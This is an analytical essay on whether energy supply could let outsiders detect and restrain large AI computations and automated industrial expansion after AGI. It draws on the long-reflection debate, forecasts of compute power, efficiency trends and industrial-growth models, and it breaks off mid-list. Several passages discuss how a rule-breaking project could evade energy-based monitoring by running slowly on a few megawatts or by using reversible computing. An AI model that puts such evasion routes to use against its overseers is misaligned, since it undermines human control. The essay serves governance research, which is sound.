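# Energy supply as a means of seeing and restraining large projects after AGI

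## What does it mean to restrain large projects through their energy supply?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do the cognitive work that people do. Once it exists, AI systems and robots could carry out very large projects with little human labour, such as computations far bigger than any today or industrial build-ups in which robots and factories make more robots and factories. All of these projects would need energy, and someone would have to generate it, bring it to the site and remove the resulting heat. Restraint through energy supply means using this dependence to find large projects and to slow or stop any that outsiders judge dangerous or premature.

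Interest in the idea comes largely from a worry that an automated economy could take steps that nobody could later undo. Some philosophers think humanity should put off such steps until it has thought much harder about what it wants. Everyone would then have to wait, including those who would rather not. A world government could enforce the delay, but many people fear a world government about as much as they fear the irreversible steps. Controlling the energy supply of large projects might be a way to enforce it with less power than a world government would have.

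### The long reflection

The philosopher Toby Ord gave the best-known description of the waiting period in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's whole future. In passages that the blog post *Reading List Preview* (2022) reproduces, Ord imagines a humanity that has already made itself safe from self-destruction and so has "room to breathe". People then take their time working out which kind of future would be best, a process Ord calls the long reflection. They aim for a final answer, which might be a moral truth, if there are any, or the view people would converge on if they reasoned ideally. If neither is available, the answer would be the best settlement between views that no argument can reconcile. Ord guesses that centuries or more of reflection would be worthwhile before anyone begins major irreversible changes.

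Ord told Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in episode *#72* of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that humanity should first secure its survival, then reflect, and only then act on its conclusions, because it may be unable to revise a choice about what to do with the universe. He also granted that political debate today is far below the standard this would require.

Proposals for how long the long reflection should last vary widely. William MacAskill, another philosopher, was using the term before Ord's book came out, and MichaelA (2020), in *Quotes about the long reflection*, collected his early statements. He suggested 10,000 years in one interview and perhaps a million in another, with as little as possible locked in meanwhile. The more recent essay *For A Deep Reflection* treats a thousand-year freeze on progress as untenable, adds that Ord never meant the long reflection as an exact proposal,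 and argues that AI could get through more reflection in a few years than people could in a thousand. The length matters for energy because a restraint that has to last ten thousand years must survive every change of technology and regime along the way, while one that has to last five might rely largely on the time it takes to build power plants.

MacAskill has since made more specific suggestions. In *How to Make the Future Better*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, he proposes delaying the start of widespread resource extraction or space settlement to keep options open. Part of his reasoning is that the sun puts out roughly a billion times as much energy as falls on the Earth, so a country or company that reached the solar system's resources first could outgrow all the others without fighting anyone. The restrictions he suggests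 range from outright bans to norms that take effect only once a condition is met, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of the Earth's. He offers these as ideas to investigate, and expects many of them to turn out misguided or even harmful.

### Why look for a physical input?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the whole plan is a mistake (*‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, 2021). According to the excerpt in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, irreversible change is ordinary. Many small local choices push in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to something that people could reverse only with enormous effort. Stopping that for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive global coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* records a related criticism that first making humanity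 safe would almost certainly require large irreversible decisions, including some about global governance and space, which the reflection is supposed to precede.

In *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode about the book, Ord recommended against trying to slow technological progress, and said that if one country holds off, others may run ahead and create a similar amount of risk. He would rather improve humanity's ability to decide. The proposal to restrain projects through their energy supply is therefore not Ord's, although its goal comes from him.

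A world government would keep countries from running ahead, but an authority strong enough to impose a pause could also settle the future on its own terms, which is the outcome a pause should prevent. Such an authority could also emerge without anyone setting out to create it. Forethought warns in its essay that if AI improves itself quickly enough through software alone, whichever country or project controls the result might grow into something close to a world government.

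This motivates the search for a physical input that every dangerous project must consume and that several independent powers could watch or withhold. MacAskill suggests, for instance, that states might agree to build only a certain number of power stations a year. Such a limit leaves laws, religions, art and most of the economy alone, which somewhat weakens Hanson's objection, but it also gives up much of what the long reflection would require. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, lists hard-to-reverse challenges that advanced AI could bring in quick succession, including new biological weapons and the legal standing of digital minds. A pathogen needs very little electricity and a law needs none, so limiting energy could at most restrain the irreversible steps that are physically large.

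How much restraint several supplier countries can exert also depends on what each one supplies. If five countries can each sell a project all the power it needs, they can stop it only if all five refuse. If each instead supplies a different part that the project cannot do without, any one of them can stop it. People who hope for restraint without a world government would prefer something closer to the second arrangement, though not so close that a single country can extort the others.

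### Seeing a project and stopping it

Being able to notice a large project does not mean being able to prevent it. *Weaponised interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, builds a theory around this distinction. It studies how states exploit global networks that run through a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub may be able to read what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can watch all the others. It may also be able to shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. For either, the state needs not only a hub on its territory but also laws and agencies that can make the hub's operators comply.

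Their two main cases show that a state can see much of what passes through a network without having the power to cut others off from it. SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange international payments, served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. When the United States and its allies agree, they can both draw information from SWIFT and cut others off from it. On the internet, the United States could only watch. About 300 cables carry 97% of intercontinental traffic, and American agencies collected data in bulk where cables come ashore and where networks meet. But the government had no domestic institutions with which to order other states off the network, and several administrations thought open networks served American interests better anyway.

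Energy supplies vary in the same way. An electricity grid is a little like SWIFT, at least inside one country, because the operator meters its large customers and can disconnect them. By contrast, Farrell and Newman note that international oil markets are diverse enough to have no single point of control. Their warning that targets learn applies to any chokepoint. When the United States shut the Chinese company ZTE out of global supply chains, the Chinese government began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers.

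Here, an energy use is *observable* if outsiders can find and measure it, and *controllable* if someone other than the user can reduce or stop it. Neither implies the other. A satellite may find a desert site with its own generators, which no outsider can switch off. A country that exports gas can close a pipeline without knowing which turbine powers a computing site and which powers a hospital, but this control is so indiscriminate that a government would hesitate to use it.

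Energy can restrain a project, then, only if three conditions hold together:

- the project needs a lot of energy, compared with what its owners could quietly obtain;
- outsiders can see that use, early enough to respond;
- someone other than the owners can deny the energy, and is willing to.

If only the last of these fails, other countries would still know what was going on, and could bargain, threaten, retaliate or start a project of their own. Some of those responses might do more harm than ignorance would. When a project needs little energy, neither metering its supply nor being able to cut it off helps much.

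People who work on AI safety have mostly looked for points of control in models, companies and chips. In 2026 an argument began to circulate among them that energy systems may hold neglected levers too. Proponents argue that models are easy to copy and chips can be smuggled, whereas a site that draws hundreds of megawatts needs land, cooling, transformers and usually a grid connection, and officials already have a say over many of these. That could make the largest AI systems easier to find, to attach conditions to and, in an emergency, to interrupt. They accept that energy is less concentrated than chips, that operators can generate power on their own premises ("behind the meter"), and that energy almost certainly does not solve the safety problem. But they argue that a control on energy might still work when controls on software or chips have failed, because it would tend to fail for different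 reasons. That seems right, and it is a reason to investigate the levers, but it doesn't establish how strong any of them is.

### Two kinds of project

The three conditions bear differently on computation and on industry.

A large computation might be training a new AI system or running millions of copies of an existing one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in March 2025 that the biggest training runs could grow roughly another 10,000-fold before reaching limits, one of which is power. It also estimated that the computing hardware available for running AI systems was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the efficiency with which software uses that hardware about tenfold. Together, these would let the number of AI systems at a given level of ability grow about 25-fold a year. Only the hardware growth would increase demand for power, so an observer who tracked electricity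 alone would miss most of the increase in AI systems.

Industrial expansion means building mines, factories, robots and the power plants to run them. In its extreme form, the *industrial explosion*, physical production grows very fast because machines build more machines. Moving materials and building things take time and leave marks on the landscape. MacAskill therefore sees more promising ways to regulate industrial growth, at least in its early stages, than to regulate rapid improvement in software, for which he thinks enforceable laws would be hard to write.

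Computation and industry are not wholly separate, since a big enough computation needs an industry to make its chips and supply its power. Which comes first could matter a great deal. If the decisive advances happen in software, on hardware that already exists, a limit on new power stations comes too late to affect them, although it could still slow what their owners build afterwards.

### From a brain to the world economy

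Whether a project needs "a lot" of energy depends on the scale one has in mind, and the units are easy to confuse. *Energy* is an amount, like litres of water, and *power* is the rate at which something uses energy, like litres per minute. The watt is a unit of power, equal to one joule of energy per second. A kilowatt is a thousand watts, and the megawatt, gigawatt and terawatt are each a thousand times the unit before. A kilowatt-hour, the unit on a household bill, is the energy a 1-kilowatt appliance uses in an hour.

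| Power | Roughly equal to | Energy used in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 watts | One human brain | 0.48 kilowatt-hours |
| 1 kilowatt | A small electric heater, or one Nvidia H100 (a widely used AI chip) with its share of a site's cooling and other equipment | 24 kilowatt-hours |
| 1 megawatt | The average electricity use of about 800 American homes, or 1,000 H100s | 24 megawatt-hours |
| 1 gigawatt | One large nuclear reactor, or a million H100s | 24 gigawatt-hours |
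| 18 terawatts | All human energy use: fuel and heat as well as electricity | 432 terawatt-hours |

A gigawatt is an enormous amount of power for a single building but only about one part in 18,000 of what the world uses, so a project of that size would stand out locally and barely register in global statistics. The brain at the top of the table is a less comfortable comparison, because it shows that physics doesn't require a great deal of thought to use a great deal of power. Eight billion brains at 20 watts each do all of humanity's thinking on 160 gigawatts, less than 1% of world energy use. Large AI projects need so much power because of the chips available today.

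The effect of a limit also depends on whether it applies to power or to total energy. A computation that needs 24 gigawatt-hours could run for one day on a gigawatt, about the output of a large reactor. It could also run for a thousand days, a little under three years, on a megawatt, which from outside would look like the demand of a few streets of houses. A cap on power forces the slow version without forbidding the computation. That may be enough if the aim is to gain a few years for reflection, but over centuries a patient owner could finish almost any project under the cap.

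## How much power will large-scale computation need as it becomes more efficient?

The largest AI computations use more power every year, while the power needed for any given computation is falling. Outsiders who watch for heavy electricity use will therefore find the leading projects as long as those keep growing, but could miss someone who repeats today's leading work a few years later. How much that matters depends on how fast the power needed for a given task falls and how low it eventually gets.

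### Present scale and forecasts

The world's AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, according to *AI energy use*, a collection of estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI. That is close to the peak demand of New York State and well above the 19 gigawatts of the Netherlands. Epoch AI counted the chips that the large manufacturers had sold and multiplied by each chip's rated power, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networking and cooling. The data centres would need 30 gigawatts only if every chip ran at full power at once, so actual consumption is lower. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the energy used in 2025 by data centres of every kind, including those that do no AI work, at 485 terawatt-hours, an average of about 55 gigawatts.

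Individual data centers have passed a gigawatt of power capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves the AI company Anthropic, first in early November, with about 1,037 megawatts of *IT power*, the power for computing hardware alone. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50%. A newer Epoch AI count puts SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis ahead, at 1,246 megawatts. These figures are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements. About one in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4, so the order of the top two could easily be wrong.

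Epoch AI found that the record power capacity of a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. That growth may be about to slow, because the sites now under construction don't keep up that pace. The largest of them, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028, whereas doubling every ten months from Colossus 2 would give more than 4,000 by then. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), so there is little time to build a larger site that hasn't been announced, although owners could still expand the sites they have.

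In 2025, Epoch AI and the American electricity research institute EPRI forecast that the largest individual training runs would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. The computation that goes into a leading model had been growing 4 to 5 times a year. Two trends partly offset that growth. Each year, chips do about 1.4 times as much work per unit of energy as the year before, and developers were letting runs go on longer, which spreads the same work over more days. The forecast assumes that runs will lengthen by only 10 to 20% a year, because developers don't want to wait. Dividing 4.5 by 1.4 and then by 1.15 gives power growth of about 2.8 times a year, near the top of the forecast's range of 2.2 to 2.9. The forecast leaves open whether anyone could supply that much power.

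More recent figures give little reason to lower the 2025 forecast. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that training computation was growing 5 times a year. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, suggests that a leading run could need 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade if trends continue. The largest American power plant generates about 7 gigawatts, so developers would probably spread such a run over several sites. Expectations for AI's total power have risen too. Under the 2025 forecast, AI could plausibly have more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030, while Ostrovsky's extrapolation reaches 100 gigawatts in the United States alone.

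### Power for a fixed capability

All of those figures describe the frontier, the most powerful systems at a given time. But the power needed for a *fixed capability*, such as running a thousand copies of an AI system that can do a certain job, falls over time.

Part of the fall comes from hardware. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, and the record for power every ten. Capacity therefore grows 3.3 times a year and power 2.3 times, so the record sites get about 1.4 times as much computing from each watt as they did a year earlier. This matches the 40% annual improvement that Epoch AI reports for leading chips. In *To Store or To Regenerate?*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar trend among data-centre AI chips. The energy for a trillion arithmetic operations fell by about 31% a year, from 14.14 joules on a 2016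 chip to 0.44 joules on a 2024 chip.

Power is already a poor guide to how much computing a site does. Analysts measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. In Epoch AI's list, OpenAI's site at Abilene in Texas has 1,019,000 H100-equivalents on 824 megawatts, while New Carlisle has 818,000 on 1,037 megawatts. An inspector who measured only electricity would wrongly conclude that New Carlisle had more computing capacity.

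The rest of the fall comes from better algorithms, meaning designs and training methods that reach the same result with fewer operations. Suppose hardware becomes 1.4 times as efficient each year and algorithms 3 times. Together they cut the power needed for a fixed task by a factor of 4.2 each year, so a tenfold cut takes ln 10 / ln 4.2, or about 1.6 years. A task that needs 100 megawatts today would need 10 megawatts after 1.6 years, 1 megawatt after 3.2 and 100 kilowatts after 4.8. It would go from being one of the larger industrial loads in its region to using about as much electricity as 80 American homes.

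### How reliable is the threefold gain?

The estimate for algorithmic efficiency is much less certain than the one for hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) pools four estimates, three of which are close together. The computation needed to run a model that gets a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science fell 3.2-fold a year, judging by the prices of openly available models. The computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance fell 2.7-fold a year for language models (halving every 8.4 months) and 2.5-fold a year for image recognition (halving every nine months).

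The fourth estimate is far lower. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whose result Tadepalli uses, retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the differences to the largest training runs. They accounted for a total efficiency gain of 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023. Nearly all of it came from changes whose benefit grows with the scale of the computation, and only about 2.6-fold, or 9% a year, was independent of scale.

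This is a problem for the worked example, because an innovation of that kind helps a lot when training a model on hundreds of megawatts and very little when training one on 100 kilowatts. As the task shrinks, each further innovation of this kind helps less, so the threefold gain can't keep repeating all the way down. Tadepalli gives the science-test estimate half the weight and the others a sixth each, and arrives at about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. The table shows how much the choice matters, assuming throughout that hardware improves 1.4-fold a year.

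| Yearly gain from algorithms | Years from 100 MW to 10 MW | Years to 1 MW | Years to 100 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 | 13.7 | 20.5 |
| 1.09-fold (scale-independent gains only) | 5.4 | 10.8 | 16.2 |
| 2.5-fold (Tadepalli's pooled estimate) | 1.8 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| 3-fold (the worked example) | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4.8 |

Sixteen years is probably too long, since small models have improved quickly. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 models small enough for a personal computer on about a million questions, mostly from real conversations or collections of reasoning problems. In 2023 the best small models matched or beat a leading model on 23% of the questions, and by 2025 on 71%. Correct answers per joule rose 18-fold over the two years, or about 4.2-fold a year. The worked example uses the same rate, but better chips contributed more to the measured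 rise (5.9-fold) than better models did (3.1-fold), and answers per joule doesn't measure the power needed for a fixed level of ability. Answering a single question is also a much easier test than carrying out months of research, which is closer to what people running a dangerous project would want a model to do.

Some measures show much faster falls. The energy for a typical AI task has dropped at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA, and Tadepalli cites declines of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year in the price of reaching a given test score. Those prices also reflect cheaper hardware, changes in what companies charge, and *distillation*, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one. Distillation saves power for whoever uses the small model, but someone must train the large one first. This helps restraint a little, because the first project to reach a new capability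 still has to be big. A limit on big projects would also delay the smaller models that imitate their results, but only if it took effect before the large model was trained.

These rates also come from years in which people did most of the research. Tadepalli models what could happen if AI systems did that research instead, with no new hardware. In the central estimate, each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just over the twofold gain needed for progress to sustain itself. The data are very uncertain, and a self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of the simulations, a share that Tadepalli warns against reading as a probability. If it did occur, the times in the table might shrink from years to months.

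### The physical floor

There is a limit to how efficient ordinary computers can become. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. Erasing a bit forces a device that could have been in either of two states into one, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the disorder lost from the device to appear elsewhere as heat. On Earth, cooling the chip doesn't reduce the total energy needed, because the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the chip saves.

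The 0.44 joules per trillion operations that Zheng and colleagues report is 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, roughly 150 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. This ratio overstates the room for improvement, because one operation erases many bits. To multiply two 16-bit numbers and add the result to a third, a chip switches a large number of logic gates, most of which overwrite a bit. If one operation erases a thousand bits, which is only a round guess, the ratio falls to about 150,000.

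Even that would leave room for 35 years of improvement at 1.4 times a year, after which the work of a gigawatt site would take about 7 kilowatts. Engineers will probably run into trouble well before then. A signal that carries little more energy than random thermal motion flips by accident, and chips also spend much of their energy moving data, which Landauer's argument doesn't cover. The theoretical floor is still too low to guarantee that a dangerous computation will always be conspicuous.

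Landauer's limit may not set a minimum for all computers, because it applies only to erasing information. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed in 1973 that a computer can do any computation without erasing information. The machine keeps a record of every step, copies out the answer, and then runs backwards to clear the record. This method, called *reversible computing*, needs extra memory and extra steps. It saves energy only when the circuits run slowly, so an owner would need far more hardware to do the same work in the same time. No large computing site uses it today, but if chips became cheap enough, it might one day suit an owner who has a cap on power and can wait for results.

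The human brain, which runs on 20 watts, is better evidence than any of these calculations of how little power general intelligence can need. In its first 20 years, a brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an average American household uses in four months. Ostrovsky reports that training the final version of Grok 4, a 2025 model, took as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. This comparison somewhat overstates the brain's advantage, because evolution had done much of the brain's design work beforehand and a trained model can serve millions of people at once. It also doesn't show when, or whether, engineers could match the brain's efficiency. If they did, a million human-level AI workers would need 20 megawatts, about a fiftieth of the IT power at New Carlisle.

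### The precedent of uranium enrichment

Uranium enrichment has had a similar gain in efficiency. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, so that uranium can fuel most reactors or, at much higher levels, a weapon. For decades the main industrial method was gaseous diffusion, which used around 2,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity per separative work unit, the industry's measure of how much enriching a plant does. Gas centrifuges use about 50 kilowatt-hours for the same amount of work.

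France has enriched uranium by both gaseous diffusion and centrifuge at Tricastin, in the Rhône valley. At full production, the diffusion plant, which closed in 2012, used most of the output of three nuclear reactors next door. The centrifuge plant that replaced it can do about two-thirds as much enrichment using a few tens of megawatts.

In 1960, looking for gigawatt electrical loads with no obvious customer would have been a good way to find large uranium enrichment plants. The switch from gaseous diffusion to centrifuges removed most of that signature, even at plants that nobody was trying to hide. Governments now monitor enrichment mainly through inspections, accounting for nuclear material, and export controls on specialised equipment. Any agreement that had defined a worrying plant by its electricity use would have needed rewriting.

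The saving also came with a new kind of machine, so no one could have predicted it by extrapolating the steady improvement of diffusion plants. The trends in the table may likewise be a poor guide if someone finds a fundamentally better way to build or train AI systems. Even without such a discovery, an improvement of 4.2-fold a year would produce the same fiftyfold saving in under three years.

When uranium enrichment became fifty times more efficient, its electricity use collapsed. This happened because a fleet of reactors needs a certain amount of fuel, and once the operators have it they have little reason to enrich more. AI companies, by contrast, have shown no sign of having enough computing.

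### Why competing projects stay large

A company racing others has strong reason to use its efficiency gains to do more computing. If two rivals have equally good chips and algorithms, the one with twice the power can do twice the work, however efficient both become. Power is also a small part of the cost of AI computing, so a company that can afford the chips can usually afford the electricity, as Ostrovsky points out.

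OpenAI is the clearest case, because it has disclosed its computing capacity in units of power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts that capacity at 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Over those two years, its power capacity grew roughly ninefold, while the amount of computation it could run grew about 17-fold because its chips became more efficient. OpenAI could have used the more efficient chips to run the same amount of computation as in 2023 with less electricity, but it chose to expand.

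The same has happened across the industry. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025 despite the tenfold fall in energy per task, and the IEA expects data centres of all kinds to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about twice the 2025 figure. One reason is that people now give AI more demanding tasks. Making a video, or having an AI agent carry out a long task, can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Efficiency gains let companies run more agents on each chip, and the companies also bought more chips.

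So efficiency gains won't necessarily reduce the power that the largest projects use, and the front-runners in a race will probably still need gigawatts. That helps an observer tell who is ahead, but it makes a limit on power much less useful, because a fixed limit would allow more computation every year. If each project were capped at 100 megawatts and efficiency improved 4.2-fold a year, then after four years each project could do work that would take 31 gigawatts today, about the capacity of all the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025. To hold the permitted amount of computation steady, governments would have to lower the cap by three-quarters every year. They would also have to agree on how fast algorithms were improving, which researchers still can't settle.

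The argument from competition also depends on a race, which a long reflection is supposed to suspend. If everyone else has stopped, a project that breaks the agreement doesn't need to outspend the richest companies in the world. It only has to get somewhat further than its rivals, so it can run slowly and efficiently on a few megawatts. Running slowly would give others more time to discover it, but finishing sooner would take more power, so its owners would have to weigh one against the other.

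## How fast could an automated economy expand its energy supply?

Better chips and algorithms can reduce the power a computation needs, but industry has much less room to cut its energy use. Chemistry sets a minimum amount of energy for extracting a metal from its ore. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that minimum, and decades of engineering have hardly changed the ratio. So an owner who wants a thousand times as many factories will need roughly a thousand times as much energy, and will have to build the power plants to supply it. Other people can notice and respond while the owner builds them.

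### Three stages of growth

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides the growth into three stages.

In the first, AI directs human workers. Cameras and microphones let it watch what each person does, give instant advice and reorganise whole firms. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold. More productive workers would contribute a factor of 2, better-run organisations a factor of 3, and people who move into manual work after AI takes over their office jobs another factor of 2.

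In the second stage, robots replace the workers, so growth no longer depends on the number of people. In 2022, American manufacturing produced goods worth about half of the physical capital it used, which suggests that such capital could reproduce itself in roughly two years. Assuming AI would manage production better, Davidson and Hadshar guess that the number of robots would at first double in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling.

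The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of larger things. Small organisms reproduce faster than big ones, and the same may be true of machines. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar think robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks. They expect energy to limit the final number of robots before raw materials do.

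They describe all this as rough, and the tenfold gain in the first stage looks too high. Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, studies the same process in much more detail in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* (2026). He reports that a plant at the 90th percentile of its industry gets about 50% more output from its inputs than the average plant, and he thinks AI could close only about a third of the gap between good and bad plants. Energy would also limit the gain, because even if better instructions help workers waste less steel, making ten times as many steel beams still takes nearly ten times as much energy.

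### Why payback time caps growth

Binder's estimates are based on input-output tables, in which the American government records what each industry buys from every other. The latest full set, for 2017, covers 402 industries. For example, one entry might show how much electricity aluminium smelters buy for each dollar of metal they sell. Companion tables list the equipment each industry owns.

To represent an automated economy, Binder takes out the workers and charges each industry for robots and computing instead. These turn out to be cheap. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour earns back its price in six weeks. He then looks for the fastest growth the economy could keep up if it reinvested everything it made. In symbols:

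x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of every industry. Ax is the materials that production uses up, Dx is the equipment that replaces what wears out, and gBx is the new equipment needed to grow at rate g. The maximum growth rate is the highest g at which the two sides can balance without any industry having negative output. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find it.

A single sector can also cap growth. Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day. Its *energy payback time*, the time it needs to produce as much energy as it took to make, is ten days. An owner who uses all the output to make new panels can add a tenth to the stock each day, so the growth rate can't exceed one divided by the payback time. The doubling time is ln 2 (about 0.69) divided by the growth rate, which here gives about seven days. This is shorter than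 the payback time because the first new panels help make the later ones.

Building steel mills takes steel, and building machine tools takes machine tools, so every sector has a payback time of this kind. Binder calculated these times for two versions of the automated economy, one that uses today's mix of energy sources and one that runs entirely on electricity from the kind of solar farm companies build now.

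| | Today's energy mix | All-electric, with today's solar farms |
|---|---|---|
| Payback time, electricity generation | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Payback time, oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Payback time, machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Payback time, iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Growth cap for the whole economy | 1.15 a year | 0.48 a year |
| Doubling time at that cap | 7 months | 17 months |

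With today's energy mix, no single sector comes close to determining the cap on growth. Even if energy cost nothing, the cap would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year. In the solar economy, electricity generation alone would limit growth to 0.64 a year, not far above the cap for the whole economy. An economy without fossil fuels can therefore grow little faster than it can build power plants.

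The seven-month doubling couldn't last long anyway. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. Coal and gas would last much longer, but burning them on that scale would do severe damage to the climate.

Both caps assume that the economy reinvests everything, whereas people today consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Binder says that an economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months. Binder also responds to the common objection that nobody would want so much stuff, arguing that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. But a tenfold increase is only a little over three doublings, so growth much beyond that would need some other motive, such as an arms race or endless demand for computing.

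Another objection is that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. It comes from a user of the Effective Altruism Forum who reposted Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder. The objection is correct, since the analyses put a cap on growth and most economies grow far more slowly than they could. Anyone who wants to restrain a project still needs to know the cap, because it shows how little time they might have if the project's owner is determined.

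### The slow start

An automated economy couldn't reach these rates immediately, because rich countries make many consumer goods and services but little of the machinery that makes other machinery. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* (2026), Binder models how the American economy would shift toward making more of this machinery while holding consumption at its present level.

He finds that energy production could not double within the first two years after full automation, even if the economy reinvested everything else it made. The fastest case takes 2.4 years and assumes that factories run day and night and new equipment can be used immediately. Realistic construction times raise that to about four years. If people save only 30% of their income and construction takes a year on average, the first doubling takes nearly seven years. The second doubling is much quicker than the first. With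 half of income saved and a six-month construction delay, the first takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3.

Machinery and metals would double in months, because the economy starts with so little of them relative to what fast growth needs. Energy would grow more slowly, because it is already a big part of the economy and power plants take a lot of equipment. Someone who watched only electricity statistics would therefore notice an industrial explosion rather late, and would probably see it sooner in orders for machine tools.

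The four-year delay applies to a whole national economy, and a single project might avoid most of it. Binder also considers a simpler model, in which investors put part of the country's output into a separate, fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. The sector's output matches the rest of the economy in about five years if they divert 13% of GDP each year, and in about twelve if they divert 0.1%. For the United States, 0.1% is around $30 billion a year, which a large company could afford. Because the sector grows exponentially, the size of the initial investment has little effect on the timing, so a rule that limited how much anyone could invest would delay its growth by only a few years.

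### What delays do to fast growth

The calculations so far assume the production methods of 2017, which engineers designed for high wages and low interest rates. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* assumes the automated economy can switch to other methods that people have already used somewhere.

An automated economy could do without offices and canteens. Its machines could be less durable, because an owner who expects the economy to double every year gains little from a machine that lasts thirty years. Some old methods would also become attractive again. A 1947 steel mill employed far more people than a modern one but needed less machinery per ton of steel, and cheap robots could supply the extra labor. With these changes, Binder estimates that the economy could grow at a rate of 1 to 2 per year, doubling every four to eight months. He is confident about eliminating offices but much less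 sure how far durability could be reduced.

At these speeds, the time it takes to build things starts to matter a great deal. Suppose equipment could produce new equipment at a rate r if everything worked immediately, but each new item takes a time T to come into use. The growth rate g then satisfies

g = r × e^(−gT)

A compulsory three-month wait before any new plant could start up would slow an economy that could otherwise grow at a rate of 1.15 a year to about 0.92. It would slow one that could otherwise grow at 30 a year to about 6.3, so that it doubled every 40 days instead of every eight or nine. The wait would therefore do the most good where outsiders have the least time, provided that the owners obeyed it.

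Binder's faster estimates leave out the possibility that governments would impose such a rule, because they assume that AGI removes regulatory delays altogether. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, which introduces the interview with him, describes yearly doubling as holding even under heavy regulation. That seems too strong, because the yearly figure is based on the costs of existing American factories. It therefore includes the cost of complying with existing rules, but leaves out the possibility that a government refuses permission to build.

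Binder expects refusals to fail eventually, because an automated economy could grow almost anywhere and some country would accept the profits. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* (2024), the researcher Carl Shulman accepts that cities such as San Francisco have made building very difficult, but he points out that China and Dubai have built whole cities very quickly, and he expects more places to allow construction when it pays much better. Both replies address whether growth would happen somewhere, and do not show that a government would be unable to slow a project on its own territory if it wanted to.

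### A solar plant built to last a year

Binder then asks how fast energy supply could grow with better technology. He considers solar power the best candidate. Fossil fuels run out and warm the climate, while fission plants are large and slow to build. Fusion plants would probably be slower still, if they work at all. Today's solar panels take about a year to produce the energy used to make them, mainly because manufacturers build them to survive outdoors for 25 years. If the energy supply doubles every few months, panels don't need to last that long, so Binder designs a system to last one year.

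The panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick that weighs about 100 grams per square metre. Robots would roll it out over the ground and pin it down with steel staples. It contains two thin layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light very well, with each layer tuned to a different part of the spectrum. At a sunny site, each square metre would produce 40 watts, averaged over day and night. Iron-air batteries provide power after dark. They turn iron ore into metallic iron as they charge and let the iron rust as they discharge.

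To deliver one watt of steady power at a distance of 1,000 kilometres, Binder estimates that builders would have to spend 0.90 megajoules:

- 0.15 on the panels;
- 0.17 on the batteries;
- 0.57 on cables, converters, towers and transmission lines.

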